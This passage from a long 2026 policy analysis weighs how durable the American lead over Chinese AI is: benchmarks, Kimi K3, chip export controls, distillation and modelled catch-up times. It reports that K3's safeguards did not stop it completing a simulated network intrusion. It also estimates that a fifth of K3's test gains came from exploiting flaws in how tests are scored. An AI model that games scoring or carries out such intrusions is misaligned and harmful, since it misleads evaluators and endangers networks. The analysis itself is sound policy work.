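Public tests probably make the weaker models look better than they are. Anyone can download the questions, so developers can train on them, by accident or on purpose. This may be why open models look about four months closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. The gap also depends on when it is measured, because it widens with each American release and narrows with each Chinese one.

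These figures describe only released models. OpenAI canceled a release in September over safety concerns, and laboratories may keep stronger systems that outsiders never test. For released models, a raw lead of roughly half a year fits most of the evidence.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Some of the smallest estimates of the American lead came after the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model. Analysts thought it could narrow the lead to weeks, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. But K3 still trailed the best American model, Claude Fable 5, on the tests whose results Moonshot chose to publish. Of those 35 tests, K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 on only 12, though it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and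 GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to a count by scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testers, found a larger gap in hacking. The testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29.

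K3 nevertheless completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. Anyone with enough chips to run K3 has a model that can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network by itself once it has a foothold. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into.

In October Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro. On one index it took 93 days to match an earlier closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On another it scored 46 or 47, which was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. Asia Society's estimate of two to three months is therefore plausible for some skills soon after a Chinese release, but K3 didn't show that China had caught up.

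### Why the gap in chips is wider

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of AI compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%. This advantage produces a lead of only a few months because even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train frontier models, so a Chinese company can train a competitive model by concentrating the chips it has. It then has fewer left for trying out new ideas and serving customers.

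The gap between individual companies can be even larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Those two are small, and the gap would be smaller for a much larger company such as Alibaba.

China can't easily make up the difference at home because it lacks the best chipmaking machines. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has ever built machines that print with it, and export controls keep those machines out of China. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, has to print fine circuits in several passes on older machines, and each extra pass can introduce errors. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, SMIC's process yields fewer working chips, and those chips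 perform worse. The paper predicts that catching up will take many years.

Controls on chipmaking equipment matter more in the long run than controls on chips. A shipment of Nvidia chips adds a fixed amount to China's compute, and newer chips soon outclass them. But a factory with ASML's best machines could make better chips every year.

Huawei, which designs the leading Chinese AI chips, depends on factories like SMIC's. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that Chinese chips were already taking over the domestic market in August. But a growing share of that market doesn't mean that Chinese factories make enough chips, or good enough ones, for frontier training. Nvidia chips in foreign data centers were crucial to developing Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information.

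### American chip policy in 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its policy on chip exports in 2026. In January, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) agreed to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is from Nvidia's older Hopper generation but is still powerful.

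Beijing then restricted the imports itself. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their American licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those chips had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

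Chinese companies had two other ways to use American chips: smuggling and renting. The scale of smuggling is hard to establish. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Guidance in June confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a license to buy advanced chips, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). But a Chinese company could rent chips that somebody else had bought.

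A rule that took effect on November 19 largely closes this gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know the data center will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The limit is, according to KIberblick, equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far too few to train a model like K3 in a reasonable time. It also applies to groups of data centers linked as one system.

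The rule is weaker on chips already installed. Data centers that were serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat works only on operators who want to buy more American chips. Chinese companies might also rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. They could run finished models that way, but training one large model across scattered sites is much harder.

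Early signs suggest that the pressure is working. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its foreign computing power entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai, now also known as Zhipu AI, has missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies have made their models harder to distill. Tencent has also announced a delay, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Most of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies that want the controls lifted could gain by exaggerating the damage. But if the insiders are right, China's catch-up time is now longer than its raw lag suggests.

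### Parrack's calculation

In a paper for Forethought, Parrack examines whether the United States' advantage in chips would let it slow AI R&D and still keep its lead over China. His summary of the paper, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), starts with a national compute advantage of about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, because the American chips are divided among competing companies.

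Parrack thinks that with 3.5 times as many chips, the American laboratory would work about 1.9 times as fast if both sides had equally capable models. The speedup is smaller than the chip advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and each extra experiment tends to teach researchers less. His numbers imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9.

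An American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% (1/3.5) of its own compute. It could use the other 71% for safety, security and serving customers. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43% of its compute left.

Suppose that China as a whole has one unit of compute and the United States as a whole has nine. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, China has half a unit left for using AI and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. Parrack concludes that the United States could run several AI systems to defend against every one that China uses to attack. The table shows how that margin changes with the assumptions. Unless otherwise noted, China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that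 amount.

| Change to the calculation | American compute left for use, compared with China's |
|---|---|
| None | 17 times as much |
| The United States spends twice as much as China on research | 16 times |
| Four American companies each match all of China's research | 14 times |
| The national advantage is 6.4 to 1, as RAND's shares imply | 12 times |
| China puts only a tenth of its compute into research | 10 times |
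| Chip sales cut the national advantage to 2 to 1 | 3 times |

The United States keeps its margin under every change except the last. Its advantage in research speed is more fragile. If speed grew only with the fourth root of compute, 3.5 times as many chips would make research 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.9. Beijing could also pool China's chips by merging laboratories. Four laboratories that each had 1/3.5 of the leading American laboratory's compute would together have slightly more than it does. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, but that would be a much bigger intervention than a cap on research.

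The figure of 1.9 also fits poorly with recent history. If Chinese laboratories worked at little more than half the American speed, they would fall almost six months further behind every year. If they had started level in 2023, they would have been well over a year behind by April 2026, when CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The American advantage in chips may have been smaller in earlier years, but it is likely that Chinese laboratories also gained from American research, or that following is easier than leading. Either would shorten the time China needs to catch up.

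Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or research secrets, and he thinks a slower pace would give American laboratories time to improve their security. He also argues that pacing might lose them almost no time, because accidents slow a company that rushes. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. This is a fair point about one company in one year, but its competitors kept working, and a cap would slow them too.

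The calculation also assumes that running more AI can make up for having worse AI. That may be true for some work, but nine copies of Kimi K3 would not have helped with the 41 browser flaws, because K3 never gained full control. If a country's models fell clearly behind, its extra chips might be useless for the most important tasks. The chip advantage is therefore a good reason to accept pacing that keeps American models roughly level with China's, but not pacing that lets China get far ahead.

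Parrack's argument applies only to limits on research. A freeze on new data centers, such as the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed, would erode the advantage he relies on.

### Reasons to doubt the chip lead

The chip shortage has forced Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. Z.ai says that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. If that is right, better design can make up for part of the shortage. But efficiency also helps developers with more chips, who can run more experiments to find improvements and then apply them to larger models. Largely for this reason, the think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the efficient Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had not made compute less important.

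Electricity is a more serious American weakness. China added about 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and the United States about 60, according to *US vs China*, an anonymous online dashboard and not a strong source. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* also describes China's energy advantage as growing. For now China is short of chips, not power, and it can't train models without chips however much electricity it has. But cheap electricity lowers the cost of running inefficient chips, so it will help China more as SMIC's output grows. American companies could buy chips faster than they can connect them to the grid, and counting chips would then overstate the American lead.

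China's emphasis on putting AI to use, which JPMorganChase says is growing, may also help it get more out of each chip. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April about national programs to bring AI into manufacturing, drug discovery and government services. A robot on an assembly line can often run on a small model, and China has enough chips for that. Parrack's estimate that the United States could run nine times as many AI workers therefore doesn't measure how many of them American factories and government offices will use.

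Export controls may be the weakest part of the US lead in chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce its predecessor's worldwide licensing system for chips, agreed in January 2026 to consider H200 sales, and tightened the rules on renting chips in November 2026. The November rule is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions connected to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. A president who treats the controls as part of a trade relationship could give them up in a trade deal. If he did that during a slowdown, the United States would give up time and its advantage in chips at once.

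### How long the lead has to last

If transformative AI is close, the chip lead only has to last until it arrives. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. The project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

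China is very unlikely to close the chip gap that quickly. To erase a ninefold disadvantage in two years, it would have to triple its compute relative to America's every year. *Why America Wins* predicted that SMIC would still be catching up in 2027 and 2028. If Moonshot's warning is accurate, the company's next major model would not appear until mid-2027. Chips also matter more once AI does the research, because a laboratory can have only as many AI researchers as its chips can run.

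But short timelines also make lost months more harmful, because even a small gap could widen quickly once AI speeds up its own development. Parrack's version of pacing mostly avoids this danger, because American companies would still do at least as much research as their Chinese rivals. Under a complete stop, the extra chips would no longer help the United States compete.

If the United States delayed transformative AI from 2027 to 2029, as Amodei's hope for an extra year or two implies, the controls would also have to hold for two more years while Chinese factories improved. According to EconoTimes, Alibaba expects the growth of its cloud business, which depends on having chips, to slow over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. That is one company's forecast, but it suggests that 2027 may be an unusually good year for the United States to slow down, and that each later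 year could be worse.

If the forecasts are wrong and transformative AI arrives only in the late 2030s, China's electricity and its work on chipmaking machines will matter much more. A long American slowdown in 2027 would then have used up time on models that were not yet very dangerous, and by the decisive years China could make many more of its own chips.

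## How much China's progress depends on American progress

If Chinese developers get much of their progress from American work, an American slowdown would slow them too, even without a treaty and regardless of what Beijing wanted. The American lead would then last longer than a simple calculation that treats China's speed as fixed would suggest.

### What a follower gets from the leader

A developer that is behind saves money because someone else has already paid for the failed experiments. According to Epoch AI, knowledge can spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or work out from public information how a rival did something. Sometimes it is enough to know that a breakthrough is possible, because other laboratories pour effort into it once one has achieved it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile.

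Some observers call China's strategy "fast follow", according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. If the leader stops, the follower can keep copying what already exists, but each month there is less left to copy. Eventually it has to rely on its own research, which Chinese developers may find hard. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he has no inside information, but he thinks switching from following to leading would be difficult and expensive for China, and would take a while even if America paused completely.

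Open-weight models spread knowledge faster than research papers do, because outsiders can study the whole system. At present this probably helps American developers too, since they can study Chinese models. *America First* notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American laboratories now rely on.

Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) can close the whole gap overnight, while most copying closes only part of it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, warned that American security was so weak that if the United States sprinted to superhuman AI, China could get the same system almost at once.

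The effect on China also depends on whether American companies slow their training or their releases. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so if the companies kept training but released less, Chinese developers would have fewer new model outputs to learn from. They could still hire staff from those companies or steal from them by spying.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation is the best-documented of these channels. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. A paper from November 2024 shows how the method works. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of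 Alibaba's models.

Distillation, which trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, appeals to a developer short of chips because it has to obtain each answer that takes a lot of computing only once. But distillation passes on only selected skills, and the developer still needs chips to train the new model.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign through almost 25,000 accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, collected the figures from both accusations.

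| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics |

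Some details suggest careful planning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning to train on. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed in unrelated customers' requests to make the pattern harder to spot.

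Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts of exchanges. Anthropic also has a stake in the claim because it wants tighter chip controls and argues that distillation makes them more necessary. Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much a model improved. Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on what developers extract from American models, but it didn't estimate how large that part is.

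None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese government did answer later accusations. At talks in Chengdu in July, its officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne. American officials then accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusers had no evidence, that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that American companies distilled Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance and called a warning from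 American intelligence agencies a smear, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The timing argument is only partly convincing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about five weeks before K3 appeared, so Moonshot can hardly have built most of K3 from Fable's answers. But developers can add distilled examples late in training, and MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new Claude model. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

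### What lay behind Kimi K3

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, tried to estimate how much Kimi K3 depended on American progress. He was guessing at the reasons for the sharp rise in its test scores, not for everything it can do. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his estimate.

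| What contributed to K3's unusually large gains on tests | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at the tests | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating, such as exploiting flaws in how a test is scored | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| New ideas that Western frontier models did not already use | 10% |
| Real improvement on unfamiliar kinds of problem | 10% |

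Leech guessed that the 15% for distillation splits into 3% from directly imitating Claude's answers, 5% from Moonshot's own training examples, which frontier models graded, and 7% from having K3 produce many answers and keeping those that a frontier model judged best. By this estimate, most of the benefit came from using stronger models to grade examples and answers, and little came from copying their text.

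Other observers also thought distillation contributed to K3's performance but explained only part of it. One user found that K3 introduced itself as Claude about one time in ten, and *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) put the rate at 15%. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thought distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3's size probably helped too. Its provisional combined score on Epoch AI's measure fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

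Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the first stage of training. Mowshowitz thinks it was closer in the later stages, at least partly because of distillation. If so, distillation may make the American lead look shorter on tests than it is in the underlying work.

One commenter suggested that K3 is weak at hacking because Moonshot had no answers to copy for the many hacking tasks that Claude Fable 5 refuses. He thought it more likely, though, that open-weight models were worse at hard reasoning. If refusals were the cause, that would be evidence that Chinese models lag further wherever American companies withhold their models' answers.

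The total contribution of American work is therefore unknown. Leech's 15% is distillation's share of one model's test gains, and leaves out what Moonshot learned from published research or from people who had worked elsewhere. SCSP acknowledges that test scores alone are not enough to separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. *America First* suggested measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models, but nobody has done so.

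### How a six-month lead could last a year

Without such a measurement, the economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes a raw lead and a catch-up time, then calculates how much the follower must be getting from the leader for both to be true.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's monthly progress has two parts. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap, *G*. When the leader halts, the gap therefore shrinks by *a* + δ*G* each month. Diffusion contributes less as the gap narrows, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. It draws level after

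T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, the follower is getting four times as much progress from the leader as from its own work.

If the follower had been keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed, G / (a + δG). The ratio of catch-up time to raw lead is then (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. This ratio is 1 without diffusion and grows as the follower depends more on the leader.

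If the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve months, the ratio is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 80% of the follower's progress. Suppose both countries had been advancing by one unit a month, with the follower six units behind, and the leader then stops.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap, in units | Follower's speed, in units a month |
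|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in another six. By the end it has almost nothing left to copy, so it moves only as fast as its own research allows, which is a fifth of its former pace.

If the catch-up time stays at twelve months but the raw lead is only four, *u* rises to 15.8 and diffusion has to supply 94% of the follower's progress. With a raw lead of eight months, *u* is 1.4 and the share falls to 58%. Anyone who thinks the American lead is very short but that China would still need a year to catch up must also believe that China does almost no useful research of its own. That is hard to believe, because American companies have adopted techniques from Chinese laboratories.

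A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because the follower's gains from diffusion shrink to nothing before it catches up. If the leader goes more slowly than that, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

In the example, the leader would eventually lose its lead if it slowed to less than a fifth of full speed. At a tenth, this would take about 16 months. At half speed it would stay ahead, but the gap would settle at 2.2 units. If the leader then had to stop, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of twelve. So a country can keep its lead and still lose much of the time it would have to respond to trouble.

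### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. In it, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Gan derived this share, which nobody has measured, by calculating how much diffusion would make a six-month raw lead consistent with a twelve-month catch-up time.

Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the raw lead was about four to eight months and that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It allowed more time than the raw lead because it thought much of China's progress came from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The 81% is therefore not independent evidence that China depends heavily on America, because the twelve-month estimate was already based on that belief.

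One check on the figure is how fast China's own research would have to be. In Gan's main scenario, Chinese research runs at 13% of the American speed when the two sides have equally capable models. Gan calculates that the leader could match that speed with 1.7% of its compute. Parrack's estimate, based on chips, is much higher, with a Chinese laboratory at about 53% of American speed.

Gan also calculates catch-up times for followers that depend less on the leader, keeping the raw lead at six months.

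| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Its own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None, with equal compute | 100% | 4.4 months |

With Parrack's 53%, China's diffusion share would be about a quarter and its catch-up time about seven months. His figure is also an estimate, but it doesn't start from a guess about how China would respond to a halt. Until someone measures diffusion directly, it would be risky to plan an American pause on the assumption that China needs a full year to catch up.

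A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the raw lead. Compute keeps growing, so the follower would have more chips than the leader had six months earlier and could make the same progress faster. Large American chip sales would bring China closer to matching American compute.

### American rules that could raise the total danger

Gan also calculates how domestic pacing rules would change the risk of catastrophe if the follower kept racing. The scenario runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If nobody slows down, the leader's own AI has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe during that period. Both numbers come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan further assumes that the follower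 learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

The results also depend on what happens after one country finishes. In Gan's main version, the winner somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. In the alternative, the other country continues until it finishes too.

| American policy while China races | Chance of a catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
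|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Only 5% of compute for making AI more capable, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly cap on risk | 97% | 99% |

The last two policies make American AI safer. If China didn't exist, requiring older models would cut the chance of an American catastrophe from 75% to 68%, and the cap would cut it to 65%. But in the main version, both policies make the world more dangerous than a race would. They slow the United States mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. That gives China time to catch up with a system that is equally capable but less carefully controlled.

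This is a serious problem for some current proposals. The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and considers a well-run cap on risk the ideal rule. It wants development to slow most near the end because time for safety work is most valuable then. Amodei's proposed waiting period would have a similar but much shorter effect. The AI Futures Project says the government could relax its cap if China sped up, which might avoid the worst of these results.

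Going too slowly throughout can also backfire. If the United States spent 25% of its compute on safety and only 0.85% on capability research, about the least that would keep it ahead, the total risk in the main version would be 67%, including 64 percentage points from Chinese AI. American developers would have almost eliminated the danger from their own systems, but China would have had more time to cause a disaster.

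The comparison between the two versions is more useful than the percentages themselves, which aren't forecasts. It shows how much the case for a unilateral pause depends on what an American victory would accomplish. If winning doesn't stop dangerous Chinese AI, a year's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

### Security can make China less dependent

The hope that an American slowdown would also slow China depends on American knowledge continuing to leak. Amodei's plan is meant to stop the leaks. Tighter security would protect the American lead, but Chinese developers might learn to manage without American help as a result, and a later American slowdown would then affect them less.

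Better security clearly helps at first. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens China's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, if China's own research doesn't change. Slowing that research by a quarter, perhaps through chip controls, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months.

But Chinese developers have reasons to rely less on distillation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained Alibaba's model on o1's answers warned that relying on it too much could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. The simple version of Gan's model shows roughly what would happen if developers took that advice. Suppose the United States halves the leaks and then continues at full speed until the gap stops changing.

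| Situation | Raw lead | Catch-up time | Slowest American speed that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks continue as before | 6 months | 12 months | 20% of full speed |
| Leaks halved | 12 months | 24 months | 20% |
| Leaks halved, and China doubles its own research speed | 9 months | 13.5 months | 41% |
| Leaks halved, and China triples its own research speed | 6 months | 7.5 months | 61% |

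Tighter US security lengthens the time China needs to catch up, unless China more than doubles its research speed. Even a doubling would make a long slowdown harder, because the United States would have to move twice as fast as before to be sure of staying ahead. China's chip shortage makes such a speedup difficult for now, and the delays at Moonshot and Z.ai in November suggest that Chinese developers had not yet found a replacement for American chips and models. The United States would probably have the most room to slow down after it had stopped the leaks but before Chinese laboratories had adapted.

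## What China would do if the United States slowed

Chinese developers might slow down simply because they had less American work to copy. But people in China will also make their own decisions, and premise 2, that China would not slow in response, is a forecast of those decisions.

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing depends on how China responded. If American laboratories worked at half speed for a year while Chinese laboratories carried on as before, a nine-month American lead would shrink to three months. The lead would disappear if Chinese laboratories worked a quarter faster, and would stay at nine months if they halved their speed too.

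Observers interpret China's aims in three ways. Some think it is racing to build the most powerful AI and would take advantage of any American slowdown. Others think Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and would continue whatever American laboratories did. A third, more hopeful group thinks China's leaders fear losing control of AI and would welcome a slower pace. Each view has some evidence, partly because people in China have different priorities. Officials talk mostly about adoption and order, and the state's money goes largely to robots, chips and industry. Several companies say they are aiming for AGI, while a small group of researchers warns about losing control.

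### The Chinese reaction to the calls for a slowdown

On July 17, eleven days before the American employees published their statement, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He presented a new 29-country AI organization and urged governments to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026), published after the statement, reported no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down.

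China officially replied to Amodei's September essay two days later. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development, but did not address whether the models were dangerous or what China would do if American companies slowed down.

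State media focused on the motive behind the proposal, which they called a "Cold War playbook". Qi quoted the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. The experts Qi interviewed thought Washington's refusal to slow down was also meant to contain China.

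Trump said a slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media said the people proposing one wanted to hold China back. Each was describing half of Amodei's plan. Slower American research would give China time, and tighter controls on chips and distillation would offset that advantage. The Chinese reaction is good evidence that China rejects this combination, but weaker evidence of what it would do if American laboratories slowed down without the new controls, since Amodei did not propose that.

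Chinese experts gave a more detailed answer at a Hong Kong forum on December 2, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. "Development is paramount", said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and market forces, not a few chief executives, to set the pace. He proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation.

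Neither man speaks for the government, and both left more room for restraint than the headlines suggest. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which covers much of what alarms Amodei. Aviation regulators keep a new aircraft on the ground until it passes its tests. Gao's rule would work only if someone recognized such a system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set.

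### Signs of a race

The best evidence that China is racing comes from its companies. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, collected their leaders' statements. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called AGI his company's destination, and Moonshot's founder chose the company's name because he saw AGI as a moonshot. In a fall 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, treated AGI as a certainty and predicted that a self-improving superintelligence would follow.

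Some Chinese laboratories are already working toward automating AI research. MiniMax reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, about four months before Anthropic published a similar figure. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai described a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that neither laboratory called this recursive self-improvement. Automating research is useful to a laboratory whatever it believes about AGI, so American analysts who search Chinese documents for "recursive self-improvement" will miss much of the activity.

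The government has also moved a little toward pursuing AGI. Its Five-Year Plan of March 2026 encourages researchers to explore paths toward AGI, which it lists separately from general-purpose models. This weakens Chan's argument, made a month earlier, that Chinese officials usually use the term to mean only "general-purpose AI". Beijing and Chongqing have state-run AGI institutes, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes similar initiatives in Wuhan. The state now also owns part of DeepSeek, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

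All this shows ambition, but not an all-out national effort. The Five-Year Plan's summary doesn't mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The spending doesn't suggest an all-out effort either. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The four biggest American data center builders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about nine times as much per company. Chinese companies would need much more money, as well as more chips, to exploit an American slowdown fully.

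They may also see less to gain from an American pause than Americans expect. Many Chinese researchers think AGI will require robots that learn by acting in the physical world, which takes longer than having software improve software. Chan finds little sign in China of the American belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. To someone who thinks this way, an American pause mostly means that nobody is testing the next path, rather than a unique chance to get ahead.

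### AI Plus and the case for adoption

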